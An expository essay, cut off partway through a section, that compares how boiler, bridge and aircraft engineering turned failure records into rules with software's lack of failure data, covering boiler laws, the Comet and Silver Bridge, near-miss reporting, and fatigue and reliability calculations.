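# Learning from software failures: what structural and mechanical engineering recorded, what software does not, and what data would be needed

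## The claim that software lacks a record of its failures

Engineers learn from failure by recording what broke, finding out why, and changing how they build. This is partly how boilers, bridges and aircraft became safer. When a committee of the US National Academies studied how to make software dependable at a reasonable cost, it needed a similar record and found almost none. Its report, the National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), describes the available data as too limited to assess either software failures or which development methods prevent them.

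The National Research Council committee asked how dependable software is, whether it is getting better or worse, how many accidents it causes, and which methods improve dependability most for the money. It left these questions largely open because it could not collect its own data and relied on what others had gathered: a long-running internet archive of software mishaps, drawn mostly from the popular press; some entries in federal accident databases; and a small number of detailed analyses, mostly by academics working from secondhand accounts. Many companies tracked failures in their own products, but the field as a whole paid little attention to past failures.

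Software failures are hard to investigate partly because running a program rarely changes it, so a failure leaves no physical damage to examine, such as the crack in a broken spar. An investigator needs the design documents, the code and the log of what the system did, and the only people able to interpret them may work for the manufacturer, which has an interest in what the investigation finds.

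The lack of data shaped the committee's advice. It called on National Research Council readers to support repositories of accident reports detailed enough to show trends and to test methods, and it mostly declined to endorse or criticise particular tools. It put the burden of proof on the developer, who should produce a "dependability case", an argument with evidence that a particular system has the properties that matter. This is a sensible way to proceed without data, but it doesn't replace the data, because a dependability case covers only one system and finding out which methods work requires evidence from many.

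Daniel Jackson's *A Direct Path to Dependable Software* (2009) made the same complaint more concrete by comparing software with cars. Jackson also chaired the 2007 committee, so the two works are not independent sources. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, records every fatal crash and how particular models fare in crashes. Carmakers also send it data on warranty claims, defects and complaints. Researchers can use these data to link risk to design features. Jackson wrote that software had no comparable mechanism, and that no government agency was responsible for investigating software failures or even recording the fatal accidents they contribute to. Companies can often predict the defect rate of their next product from earlier ones, but they seldom share the figures.

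The evidence from cars has since grown stronger. MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* (2025) describes a study by PARTS, a partnership in which carmakers and NHTSA pool their data. Analysts matched manufacturers' equipment records with police crash reports, covering 98 million vehicles and 21.2 million crashes, and found that automatic emergency braking cut rear-end crashes by up to 52 percent in newer models. A later PARTS study, *Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury*, put the reduction in rear-end crashes with injuries at up to 60 percent. Emergency braking depends heavily on software, which processes the sensor data and triggers the brakes. Researchers can therefore measure software's effect on safety, at least when the software is part of a product whose crashes police record.

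Less has changed elsewhere. *FAIL* (2024) counts only a few detailed studies of commercial software failures and notes that researchers commonly work from news articles. It uses language models to collect failures from the news into a database, which covers 2010 to 2022 and costs about $50 to extend by a year, but such a database can contain only what reporters noticed. Comparing studies is also difficult because, according to *Reflections on Software Failure Analysis* (2022), researchers conduct them inconsistently and tend to invent new categories of defect. *Learning From Software Failures* (2025) examined only one organisation, a national space research centre, but found that engineers often learned from failures informally and ad hoc even there, though such a centre ought to be good at learning from them.

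### The terms, from one outage

On September 14, 2004, the voice system at the air-traffic control centre in Palmdale, California, stopped working, and controllers could no longer speak to the aircraft they were directing. A backup system also failed within a minute of coming on. The National Research Council committee considered this perhaps the most serious software-related near miss up to that time. It attributed the voice system's failure to a countdown timer that shut the system down when it reached zero. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) already knew about the problem. It was distributing a patch and had ordered a restart every 30 days in the meantime, but the centre did not follow the order.

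The timer was a fault, meaning a defect in a design, a part or a program, whether or not it has caused trouble. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) calls a fault "dormant" until it puts the system into a wrong state, and "active" once it does. A failure is an event in which a system does not do what people require of it. The failure at Palmdale happened when the radios went silent.

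An incident is a failure or other unplanned event that causes harm, loss or disruption. The outage was an incident because it disrupted about 800 flights. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. At least five times, aircraft came closer together than the rules allow, and press accounts credited onboard collision-avoidance equipment with keeping them apart. OSHwiki, a European encyclopedia of workplace safety, also uses "incident" for near misses, which is convenient for investigators but makes it harder to count the events that caused harm.

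Exposure is the amount of use during which a failure could have occurred, measured in hours, miles, flights or requests. The failure rate is the number of failures divided by exposure. Suppose twenty centres had each run Palmdale's voice system for a year, with one failure among them. The rate would be one failure in about 175,000 hours, or a little under six per million hours.

A standard is a published set of requirements for building or testing a product, or for its performance. Conformance means meeting those requirements, as judged by an assessor. A standard might, for example, forbid timers from cutting off a voice link without a day's warning. An assessor could certify that software conforms to this standard, but the certificate would not show whether centres using that software lose their radios less often.

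The invented rate of six per million hours is hard to interpret because software failures are systematic rather than random. A random failure comes from wear, damage or chance variation and strikes individual copies of a part at different times. Nobody can say which of a thousand pumps will seize next, but the number that seize each year may be quite predictable. A systematic failure comes from a design fault present in every copy, and it happens whenever the right conditions occur. The IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure*, using wording from an international technical report, gives the probability under those conditions as 1. Electropedia's *systematic failure* (2014) specifies that the cause can be removed only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or something similar. Bridges can also fail systematically if the design is wrong, but all software failures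 are systematic because software does not wear out. The timer failure would never occur at a centre that restarted every month but would always occur at one that never restarted, so the rate reflects the habits of the twenty centres as much as the quality of the program. *Systematic and random error in systems* (Ladkin, 2018) quotes IEC 61508, a widely used standard for safety-related electronic systems, which treats the rates of random hardware failures as reasonably predictable and those of systematic failures as not.

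### From a failure to a better rule

Turning failures into evidence about how to build things takes five steps: reporting a failure, investigating it, counting such failures relative to use, comparing the failure rates of products built in different ways, and revising the relevant rule. The models of workplace learning that OSHwiki surveys are similar. An organisation investigates, plans, acts, evaluates, and repeats the cycle if the action did not work. These models mostly concern a single organisation, though, and counting failures relative to use matters more when many organisations pool their failures.

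When a software failure goes unreported, everyone else who runs the same program keeps the fault and learns about it when their own copy fails. A missing report matters little for a worn bearing but may matter a lot for a systematic fault. Patchy reporting also probably skews the record toward spectacular failures. Records of road deaths largely avoid both problems. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) explains that the agency's fatality database is a census of every US traffic crash that kills someone within 30 days.

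If nobody investigates a failure report, it shows only that something stopped, and people tend to blame whoever was closest to the failure. An investigator at Palmdale could have stopped at the missed restart, disciplined a technician and left the timer in place. In Panama in 2001, a radiotherapy system accepted invalid data without a warning, and patients received fatal overdoses. The therapists who had entered the data later stood trial for criminal negligence. The National Research Council committee cites the case as one in which people blamed the users despite a glaring design flaw.

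A record of failures also needs a measure of exposure. According to NHTSA, 39,007 people died on US roads in 2020 and 39,254 in 2024. But Americans drove much less in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, and deaths per 100 million miles fell from 1.34 in 2020 to 1.19 in 2024, a drop of about 11 percent. Without hours of use or numbers of requests, people who count software failures can't tell whether a product is worse or just more popular.

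Even a well-measured rate doesn't show why it changed. Deaths per mile might fall because of better brakes, better ambulances or fewer drunk drivers. To isolate the effect of the brakes, someone has to compare vehicles that have them with similar vehicles that don't. The emergency-braking study could do this because the carmakers supplied their equipment records. Without that comparison, an industry can credit its good safety record to whatever rules it happened to be following.

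The last step is to change the rule and, ideally, to check whether the change worked. NHTSA began evaluating the technologies associated with its vehicle standards in 1975, and by 2014 it had evaluated virtually all the life-saving ones introduced since about 1960. NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* estimates that its standards prevented more than 860,000 deaths between 1968 and 2019. That total deserves some caution, because NHTSA was evaluating its own standards and had to estimate how many people would otherwise have died. Still, software has no shared records from which anyone could attempt a similar estimate.

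If no one revises the rule, the lesson stays with the people who learned it. OSHwiki illustrates this with a defective valve, which a plant can replace with the same model or a more suitable type. Patching the timer would have fixed Palmdale's system, while a general rule about timers that can cut off a service might also have covered systems that nobody had yet examined. Palmdale also suggests that records alone do not ensure safety. The FAA had found and understood the fault before the outage and had issued an interim rule, but the patch had not arrived and the centre had not followed the rule.

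### More failures, poorer records, untested standards

Complaints about software often conflate three claims: that it fails more often than physical products, that people record its failures less well, and that nobody has properly tested whether its standards reduce failures.

The claim that software fails more often than other engineered products has the weakest support. The National Research Council committee writes that large software projects fail at a far higher rate than other engineering projects, but by failure it means running late, overspending or being cancelled, and a project cancelled before release cannot fail in use. The committee also concedes that few of the surveys behind such figures have published definitions or raw data. Its examples of failures in use are mixed. Avionics software had figured in only a handful of incidents, while new security holes in other software appeared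 daily. Comparing how often software and bridges fail would require failure counts and a measure of exposure for both.

The argument for shared failure records would hold even if software failed less often than steel, since it rests on the other two claims. Either of those could also be true without the other. A company with good private data could test a standard on its own products, and an industry with excellent public records might never test anything. *On the efficacy of safety-related software standards* (2014) suggests that assessors may be unable to establish in advance whether a product is fit for safe use, because this may emerge only from an "unplanned experiment", namely its use in the field. If that is right, standards need failure records all the more, because the records would contain the results of that experiment.

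A practice may work even if no one has tested it, and avionics shows how hard it can be to find out. Developers of aircraft software follow a standard called DO-178B (the 1992 version, in force when the committee wrote), which requires more checking of software whose failure would do more harm. The safety record is excellent, and many in the field credit the standard. The National Research Council committee thought it likely that much of the credit belonged to the industry's aversion to risk and close attention to detail, and that the standard might help mainly by sustaining that culture. Both explanations fit the record. To decide between them, researchers would have to compare similar software written with and without the standard's practices, and they have made only a few attempts.

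## How boilers, bridges and aircraft turned failures into rules

Boilers have the longest record of the three. A steam boiler holds water far above its normal boiling point, and only the pressure inside keeps the water liquid. If the shell tears, the pressure drops and much of the water flashes into steam, which widens the tear and can bring down the building. Eighteenth-century boilers rarely exploded because they seldom worked above 10 pounds per square inch. In the nineteenth century engineers began to use 30 pounds or more, often in boilers too weak to hold it. According to Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*, many owners knew little about their equipment, and it was not unusual to put bricks on the safety valve to raise the pressure.

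### Britain before compulsory reporting

Marten, the chief engineer of a British boiler insurance company, tried to collect every available record of boiler explosions. His *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions* lists 1,046 explosions and 4,076 deaths, but he could not classify the cause of 397 of the explosions. Newspapers described the damage at length but usually left out the boiler's construction, size and working pressure. Private inspection associations published better accounts but withheld place names, so nobody could match one account with another.

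The list also over-represented disasters. One common type of boiler worked mostly at isolated collieries, and Marten had no record of most of its explosions because they seldom did enough damage to attract attention. Explosions on the list killed an average of almost four people each, compared with about one death for every three explosions among those that owners later had to report by law. Boilers had changed by then, and Marten included many explosions on ships, but part of the difference probably arose because less deadly explosions were less likely to be recorded.

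For most boilers on land, the only official inquiry into an explosion was a coroner's inquest, held only if someone had died. The engineer William Fairbairn complained to a parliamentary committee in 1870 that jurors did not understand boilers and almost always returned a verdict of accidental death. Some juries accepted theories that experiments had already refuted, such as the theory that steam inside a boiler could split into its component gases and detonate. The Franklin Institute in Philadelphia disproved this in the 1830s, partly by blowing up boilers in a quarry, but apart from its own journal it printed only 500 copies of the report (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994, *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*). A jury in Leicester still blamed the gases for an explosion in 1866, although Marten thought the manhole had weakened the shell.

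In 1855 Fairbairn helped found an association in Manchester that inspected its members' boilers, partly to remove any excuse for government inspection. By 1870 fewer than 20,000 of Britain's estimated 100,000 to 200,000 boilers were independently inspected. A parliamentary committee nevertheless rejected compulsory inspection in 1871, fearing that owners would feel less responsible for safety. It did recommend investigating every explosion, fatal or not, but Parliament did not act on this until 1882.

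### The Boiler Explosions Act and its results

The *Boiler Explosions Act 1882* (Irish Statute Book) gave a boiler's owner or user 24 hours after an explosion to notify the Board of Trade, the government department responsible for commerce. The notice had to state the place and time of the explosion, the numbers killed and injured, the boiler's purpose, and the part that had failed. The standard form also included the working pressure and the name of whoever had last inspected or insured the boiler. Anyone who failed to report faced a fine of up to £20. The Act did not require the Board to inspect boilers in advance, but after an explosion the Board could send an independent engineer or order a formal investigation in open court. It had to publish the resulting report in either case.

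The results were much more informative than newspaper cuttings. Moggridge's *Report to Board of Trade* sorted all 68 explosions of 1913–14 by cause. Deterioration or corrosion caused 20, poor design or excessive pressure 19, bad workmanship or materials 12, and attendants' ignorance or neglect nine. Four came from water hammer, in which steam drives trapped water violently along a pipe, and only four fell under "miscellaneous". Some entries are very specific. In one, rags had blocked the safety valve of a vessel used for boiling them.

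Bartrip found that the Board's reports were largely descriptive and made little attempt to generalise, but other engineers drew general lessons from them. A naval engineering paper, *Failures of Details of Machinery and Boilers Subjected to Steam Pressure*, examined a large number of the Board's investigations. One concerned a boiler about 20 years old whose plates overlapped at the seams. The overlap made the shell slightly out of round, so it flexed whenever the pressure changed, and the metal beside the seam wasted away. An examiner had passed the boiler about a year before it exploded. The paper concluded that boilers of this size and thickness don't last as long with overlapping seams as with plates that meet edge to edge under a strap. In another case, a locomotive exploded because its safety valves had jammed, most likely because cold weather had shrunk the metal around them. Drivers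 had reported the pressure gauge as faulty several times before, always in the cold. The gauge had probably been right, and nobody had recognised these incidents as near misses.

To see whether explosions became rarer or less deadly, one can compare the decade counts that Bartrip took from the 1870 committee with the annual returns that Moggridge printed.

| Period | Explosions per year | Deaths per year |
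|---|---|---|
| 1840–49 | 10 | 21 |
| 1850–59 | 25 | 49 |
| 1860–69 | 48 | 71 |
| 1882–92 | 59 | 29 |
| 1892–1904 | 77 | 28 |
| 1904–14 | 81 | 21 |

Deaths fell by more than half between the 1860s and the Act's first decade, but the fall began around 1870, twelve years before the Act passed. Bartrip offers several possible reasons. Makers had started to replace wrought iron with mild steel and to rivet by machine. Private inspection had spread, and better medical care may have saved some of the injured. An 1880 law had also made employers liable for more of their workers' injuries. Deaths fell more slowly after 1882, and it is unknown how much of that later decline was due to the Act.

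Reported explosions rose, but this may be very weak evidence against the Act. The *Boiler Explosions Act 1890* (Irish Statute Book) extended the duty to report to mines and British ships. The legal definition of a boiler was also so broad that only 29 of the 68 explosions in 1913–14 involved ordinary types of steam boiler. The sources of the others included steam pipes, bakers' ovens and a press for finishing hosiery. Owners may also have become more willing to report small explosions, which would raise the count and lower the average number of deaths per explosion.

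Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, shows that James Bryce, the president of the Board of Trade, admitted in 1895 that nobody knew how many boilers there were. He assumed between 150,000 and 200,000 and concluded that about one in 2,000 exploded each year, the same proportion as in 1871. Based on that guess, thirteen years of compulsory notices and published inquiries had not reduced the failure rate, though the wider definition may have hidden some improvement. Hansard also shows that in 1902 Parliament ordered a table of casualties with a column for the estimated number of boilers in use.

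The missing figure also made it impossible to judge whether inspection worked. In 1913–14, 29 of the 68 explosions involved boilers under inspection, while 13 involved boilers that no competent person had inspected for several years. The higher count for inspected boilers doesn't show that they were more dangerous, because it doesn't account for how many boilers of each kind ran without trouble.

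### Steamboats, insurers and the American code

American steamboats provide a better test because economists have since estimated how far passengers and crew travelled. Langlois and colleagues combined these estimates with corrected lists of explosions on the western rivers. They found that the explosion rate fell tenfold, from about 0.08 per million person-miles in 1825 to 0.008 in 1852, with little effective regulation. Congress had passed a boiler law in 1838, but they found no sign that it worked. The law gave inspectors no criteria and made them depend on fees from the owners.

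A second law, in 1852, required a yearly test in which inspectors filled each boiler with water at one and a half times its working pressure. It also required a safety valve in a locked case and let inspectors license engineers. From 1853 to 1860 explosions averaged about 0.002 per million person-miles. To separate the law from the existing trend, Langlois and colleagues fitted an equation of this form:

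ln(explosions per million person-miles) = a + b × year + c × law + controls

Here "law" is 0 up to 1852 and 1 afterwards, and the controls are the age of the fleet and how crowded the boats were. The estimate for c was −1.05. Since e^(−1.05) is about 0.35, the rate after 1852 was about 65 percent lower than expected from the trend and the controls. The effect disappeared when the researchers moved the break to 1848 or 1850, as it should if the law caused it.

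A new pump may explain some of the improvement. A boat's engine used to drive the pump that fed its boilers, so the water ran low whenever the boat stopped with its fires burning, and most explosions happened at or near docks. Shortly before 1852, many boats fitted a separate pump that kept working at the dock. The study's equation allows for one sudden change in 1852, so it can't fully separate the effect of the new law from that of the pump, which spread at about the same time. The study is also a first draft, and a few of its figures differ slightly between tables. Even so, it is closer to a test of outcomes than anything possible with the British returns.

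Factory boilers on land had no such federal law, and insurers kept the records. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company counted the defects its inspectors found as well as explosions. Cook's *A Century as a Jurisdiction* gives its totals for 1866 to 1920 as 3,832,669 internal inspections, 5,492,424 defects, of which 603,683 were dangerous, and 29,978 boilers condemned. Inspectors found roughly one dangerous defect for every six inspections over the whole period, and about one for every 17 in 1920. If Hartford counted the same way throughout, insured boilers had become much sounder.

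Unlike the British returns, these records counted every inspection, whether or not it found a fault. But they covered only boilers whose owners had chosen to insure them, and witnesses in Britain had suggested that such owners were more careful anyway. Published counts of American boiler explosions also differ. For 1880, Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* gives 170, a figure taken from Hartford's records, while ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* gives 159.

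In March 1905 a boiler exploded under a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. According to ASME, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, it killed 58 people and injured 117. ASME dates the disaster to 10 March, but *The Brockton Boiler Explosion* (1905), published a few weeks later in Hartford's magazine *The Locomotive*, gives the date as Monday 20 March. Massachusetts soon adopted a short set of boiler rules. Other states wrote different ones, so a boiler that was legal in one state could be illegal in the next.

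ASME's first boiler code, the 1914 edition, therefore addressed a commercial problem as well as a safety one. Some manufacturers objected to its pressure limits, and a Philadelphia engineer accused ASME of trying to sabotage his company. In California, which made the code part of its safety orders in 1917, local makers feared that eastern competitors would take their market. Cook reports that the state's largest maker instead built more boilers in the next three years than in the previous ten, and 30 percent more cheaply. The California orders also required boilers with overlapping seams, which had troubled British investigators, to have a larger margin between working and bursting pressure as they aged. Structural and mechanical codes commonly set numerical margins of this kind.

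### What modern boiler counts can support

Early in the twentieth century, by Cook's figures, boiler explosions killed between 400 and 500 Americans a year and injured 700 to 800. In 1997 the National Board, an association of the state and Canadian provincial officials who enforce boiler laws, published *The Trend of Boiler/Pressure Vessel Incidents*, which implies fewer than 80 injuries across North America in 1996. Even allowing for different definitions, this is a large improvement, and ASME attributes it to its boiler code. But over the same century welding replaced riveting, electric motors replaced steam engines in factories, automatic controls took over much of the attendant's work, and most states made inspection compulsory. No one compared otherwise similar states with and without the code for long enough to show how much of the improvement it caused.

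The National Board had introduced a new report form five years earlier to make its figures more consistent. Officials used it to record the type of vessel and the cause of each incident. Incidents, which included minor breakdowns, fell from 2,612 in 1995 to 2,087 in 1996, while injuries rose by about 3 percent. The National Board concluded that incidents had become fewer but more destructive. It also noted that deaths had alternately fallen and risen each year since 1992. Many places inspected boilers every two years, so it suggested that if the deaths occurred in years without inspections, this would be a clearly documented reason to inspect every year.

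The alternating pattern is weak evidence for annual inspection. Six unrelated yearly figures will alternate by chance about one time in six, and a two-year inspection cycle would make national totals alternate only if most places inspected in the same years. A better test would compare the time since last inspection for boilers that failed with the time for similar boilers that did not. Annual inspection may well be worthwhile, but showing that would require this kind of data.

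A related weakness is that the headline figures still did not account for the number of boilers, even after more than a century of counting explosions. The article acknowledges that low-pressure heating boilers have the most incidents every year because they are the most common type.

### The Comet and the Silver Bridge

Very few failures are sometimes enough to justify a new rule. The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner to carry passengers, entered service in 1952. In January 1954 one broke up near the Italian island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline stopped flying its Comets. De Havilland didn't know the cause but made dozens of modifications, many of them to protect against fire. Flights resumed in March. About two weeks later another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21 people.

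Engineers at the Royal Aircraft Establishment, a British government laboratory, then put a complete Comet in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the cabin pressure to simulate flights. The cabin split after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, including the real flights the aircraft had made before the test. A crack had started at the corner of an opening in the skin, where the stress was much higher than the designers had assumed. The cause was metal fatigue, in which cracks grow under repeated loads that would be harmless if applied once. Wreckage from the Elba crash showed a similar failure. De Havilland had tested a cabin section for many thousands of cycles without trouble, but it had overloaded that section beforehand, which probably made it more resistant to fatigue than the aircraft the company sold.

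The engineers did not need a failure rate, because they could reproduce the failure and every Comet shared the design. As a result, makers had to test whole structures for fatigue, and from 1956 American rules let them show either that a part would not crack during its working life or that the aircraft could survive if it did. But in 1977 a Boeing 707 designed to survive such cracks lost part of its tail near Lusaka, Zambia. The following year, American regulators began to require makers to calculate how fast cracks grow and plan inspections to find them in time.

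The Silver Bridge, which carried a highway over the Ohio River between West Virginia and Ohio, collapsed in rush-hour traffic on 15 December 1967, killing 46 people. Chains of steel bars held up the roadway. Each link had only two bars side by side, so the loss of one bar could bring down the whole bridge. Investigators traced the collapse to a crack in a single bar, which stress and corrosion had enlarged over nearly 40 years to a depth of about a tenth of an inch.

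Congress responded in 1968 by ordering national standards for bridge inspection. From 1971 states had to inspect bridges on federally funded roads at least every two years, and a later law extended the requirement to most other public road bridges. The rule addressed the country's lack of a consistent inspection system, but it was a poor remedy for the fault that prompted it, because an inspector probably could not have found the fatal crack without taking the joint apart. The rule also produced a national inventory, which now lists more than 600,000 bridges. Anyone who counts bridge failures can therefore calculate a failure rate, which nobody could do for British boilers.

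### Reporting what nearly happened

Both cases began with deaths, but aviation also collects reports of events in which nobody was harmed. In December 1974 the crew of an airliner approaching Washington misunderstood a clearance from air-traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier another airline's crew had made much the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the ground. That airline warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the crew that crashed.

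The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began in 1976, largely because of this accident. Pilots, controllers and others send reports to NASA, which runs the system for the Federal Aviation Administration. NASA cannot punish anyone, which gives people a reason to report their own mistakes. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can also usually avoid a penalty for it, unless it involved a crime or an accident. NASA removes details that could identify the sender, issues alerts about urgent hazards, and puts a selection of reports in a public database.

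The Aviation Safety Reporting System now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has received more than two million. These figures don't show how often anything happens, because people choose whether to report. A campaign about runway errors could double the number of reports even as the errors declined. The reports are more useful for finding hazards that nobody had thought to count, such as two waypoints with names that sound alike.

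Structural engineers in Britain copied the idea in 2005. Their scheme, CROSS, now Collaborative Reporting for Safer Structures, accepts confidential reports about building and fire safety, removes identifying details and publishes many of them with comments from a panel of experts. In two decades it has published on the order of a thousand reports, perhaps as many as ASRS receives in half a week. Structures have fewer near misses than flights do, and these often develop more slowly. Engineers may also fear losing a client if they report a bad design, and CROSS can offer them confidentiality but no waiver of penalties. Its reports are far too few to show a trend, but they can still warn other engineers about a hidden fault.

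### A warning that changed nothing in time

On 3 July 2009 a fire at Lakanal House, a 14-storey block of flats in south London, killed six people, three of them children. It spread up the outside of the building, partly through panels below the windows, and reached flats whose residents had been advised to stay where they were. After an inquest, the coroner wrote to the responsible minister in March 2013, recommending that the government clarify its guidance on fire spreading over external walls and encourage owners of tall blocks to fit sprinklers.

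The government promised to review the guidance but had not finished when fire broke out at Grenfell Tower, in west London, on 14 June 2017. Flames climbed the combustible cladding that contractors had recently added to the building, and 72 people died. The public inquiry concluded in its final report, in 2024, that by 2016 the government department responsible knew about the dangers of combustible cladding and had failed to act. No one can know whether clearer guidance in 2014 would have prevented the installation, since the inquiry also found that manufacturers had misled their customers. But the Lakanal House fire had received all the reporting and investigation that software failures usually lack, and the government still had not changed the rule.

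The minister did not have to carry out the coroner's recommendations and had no deadline for doing so. Similarly, the Boiler Explosions Act required the Board of Trade to publish its engineers' findings but did not require anyone to change a boiler because of them. Insurers could refuse to cover a dangerous boiler, but some owners went on using boilers that an insurer had rejected.

### Steam engines and software

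Nancy Leveson, a specialist in software safety, used the history of boilers in *High-pressure steam engines and computer software* (1994) to warn about computers in dangerous machinery. She argued that steam engineers had adopted high pressure before they understood why boilers burst, and that software engineers were in a similar position. In her account, computers had caused few accidents so far because engineers had been slow to give them control of anything dangerous, and that restraint was weakening.

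Later accounts of the paper say that boiler explosions in 1905 killed 14 people in Britain, which had acted earlier, and 383 in the United States. The British figure matches the official return for the reporting year 1904–5, according to Moggridge. It was one of the lowest in three decades, and the next year's was 25. The American figure is slightly below Cook's range of 400 to 500 deaths a year for that period. By ASME's count, the Brockton explosion alone would account for about 15 percent of the American deaths.

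Neither figure is adjusted for the number of boilers in each country. Boiler numbers could explain the whole difference only if the United States had about 27 times as many as Britain, or more than four million on Bryce's lower estimate for Britain. ASME puts the American total at about 100,000 in 1890 and counts more than 2,000 explosions in the preceding decade, which implies that at least one American boiler in 500 exploded each year, against Bryce's one in 2,000 for Britain. The two countries defined boilers differently and both totals are rough, but American boilers seem to have been considerably more dangerous. This doesn't show that British law was the reason, because British deaths had been falling since about 1870 and Britain did not require general inspection either.

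The comparison with software holds better for reporting than for inspection. A yearly inspection can catch corrosion because each boiler decays at its own pace, but an unchanged program would have the same faults at every inspection. Explosions caused by poor design are more like software failures, since a published report on one could warn every owner of the same model.

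## How structural and mechanical codes set safety margins

The rules for bridges, axles and aircraft come partly from failures in service. Engineers also break parts on purpose, measure the loads that parts carry, and decide how much more than its expected load a part should be able to carry. A design code is a standard that sets out the resulting calculations so that any competent engineer can follow them.

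### A fatigue curve, from Wöhler's axles to modern bolts

In the 1840s and 1850s, railway axles kept breaking under loads they had carried many times before. August Wöhler, an engineer on a Prussian railway, later recalled that experience had suggested the axles would never fail. People blamed vibration and the earth's magnetism before accepting that the axles were too weak. *A History of Fatigue* (Schütz, 1996) describes how Wöhler first measured the loads the axles carried. A pointer scratched each axle's bending onto a zinc plate, recording the largest deflection of every trip, over 22,000 km in all. Wöhler then bent an axle with a force gauge to find what load each scratch represented. The largest loads were about a third higher than the load on a stationary axle.

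Wöhler expected a railway axle to run for 200,000 miles before its bearing surfaces wore out. Severe loads came less than once a mile, so an axle that could survive 200,000 of them would be strong enough. He built machines that loaded axles and specimens repeatedly until they broke. By 1870 he had shown that axles broke from metal fatigue, which later destroyed the Comet airliners, and that a part's life depends mainly on the difference between the highest and lowest stress in each cycle.

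Later engineers plotted such results as a curve of stress against the number of cycles to failure. In 1910 the American engineer Basquin described the sloping part with a simple formula, using mostly Wöhler's data. One modern form is:

N = N₀ × (σ₀ / σ)^k

Here N is the number of cycles to failure at a stress σ, (N₀, σ₀) is the point where the curve flattens, and k sets how steeply life falls as stress rises. *Fatigue strength assessment of railway axles considering small-scale tests and damage calculations* (Filippini, Luke and colleagues, 2017) fitted this curve to test results from specimens cut from real axles. For one common axle steel, the fit gave σ₀ = 373 megapascals, N₀ = 1.13 million cycles and k = 15. At a stress 10 percent above σ₀, the formula gives a life of about 270,000 cycles, roughly a quarter of N₀. A small error in the estimated load can therefore cause a large error in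 the estimated life.

Axles in service carry both large and small loads. The usual method, Miner's rule, adds up the fraction of life that each load uses and predicts failure when the sum reaches 1. If a part would last 270,000 cycles at some stress, 27,000 such cycles use a tenth of its life. Filippini and colleagues tested this rule with a pattern of loads recorded over about 600 km on an Italian locomotive. On average, their specimens failed well before the sum reached 1. They recommended that designers allow a sum of only 0.3 and use a lower curve of stress against life, one that 97.5 percent of specimens should survive. The limit of 0.3 came from an existing German guideline, and the tests showed it was cautious enough.

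### Why tests on samples carry over to parts in service

A test on a specimen can predict the life of an untested axle because a fatigue crack depends mostly on the steel, the surface and the stress where it starts, and on the number of cycles. A test machine running at 100 cycles a second applies ten million cycles in a little over a day. No similarly short list of measurable conditions determines whether a program will fail, so passing a test is weaker evidence of how software will handle untested inputs.

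Specimens still differ from real parts. Pressing a wheel onto an axle, for example, adds stresses that a small bar doesn't have. *Fatigue crack growth in railway axle specimens* measured crack growth in small bars, checked its model against one-third-scale and full-size axles, and found that the model had to include the stresses from manufacture and from the press fit. European axle standards reduce this problem by using fatigue limits from full-scale tests, according to *Railway applications* (2020), from CEN, the European standards body. Engineers also still measure loads in service, much as Wöhler did with zinc plates. *Railway wheelset fatigue life estimation based on field tests*, by Maglio, Kabo and Ekberg, used strain gauges on a powered wheelset.

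Bridges and cranes have many kinds of joint, and each needs its own curve relating stress range to fatigue life. In *Fatigue S-N curves of bolts and bolted connections*, Maljaars and Euler (2021) collected thousands of tests to revise the Eurocodes, the European standards for structural design, and used almost 2,000 of them, all on full-size specimens. Each type of joint is rated by the stress range that 95 percent of such joints should survive for two million cycles. The older standards mostly assumed that life falls with the cube of the stress range, so that doubling the range cuts life to an eighth. Maljaars and Euler found a much flatter curve for one type of bolted joint and changed several of the ratings.

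The resulting standard, *Eurocode 3* (2025), as published by BSI, the British standards body, has fatigue rules that apply only if the builder meets a specified quality of workmanship and the owner maintains the structure and protects it from corrosion. The rules do not cover corrosion by seawater or damage from temperatures above 150°C. Most of the rules come from tests on large specimens that already contained ordinary imperfections, such as the stresses left by welding.

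Even here, some ratings are based on little testing. *Short Report 19178N*, from the German steel construction committee DASt, notes that engineers had set some earlier ratings by analogy with other joints or by calculation, and that tests did not always confirm them. The British committees voted against the 2025 standard, partly because they considered its weld-quality requirements inadequate for some of the higher ratings. BSI had to publish it anyway, and printed the objections at the front.

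### The reliability index

A fatigue curve shows how strong a part is likely to be, but not how large a margin to leave for variation in strength and load. In the models that code writers use, the strength of structural steel typically varies by about 5 percent around its mean and that of timber by about 20 percent. The heaviest load that people and furniture will put on a floor in 50 years varies more, by about 26 percent.

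Call the part's resistance R and the largest load it will meet S, both in the same units. The part fails if R is less than S. If R and S are independent and each follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, the reliability index is:

β = (mean of R − mean of S) / √(variance of R + variance of S)

The denominator is the standard deviation of the margin R − S, so β is the number of standard deviations between the average margin and zero. The probability of failure, written Φ(−β), is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies more than β standard deviations below its mean.

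Suppose a steel rod has a mean resistance of 500 kilonewtons (kN) with a standard deviation of 40, and the largest load in 50 years has a mean of 300 kN with a standard deviation of 30. Then:

β = (500 − 300) / √(40² + 30²) = 200 / 50 = 4.0

Φ(−4.0) is about 0.00003, or one failure in 32,000 rods over 50 years. If the load is less predictable, with a standard deviation of 60, β falls to 2.8 and the probability of failure rises to about one in 360. An old-fashioned safety factor, the ratio of strength to load, would not change, because the rod is still two-thirds stronger than its average load.

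Real strengths and loads rarely follow a bell curve exactly, so engineers use other distributions and calculate β numerically. The result then depends heavily on the shape of the extreme tails, where engineers have the fewest measurements.

### From a target to load and resistance factors

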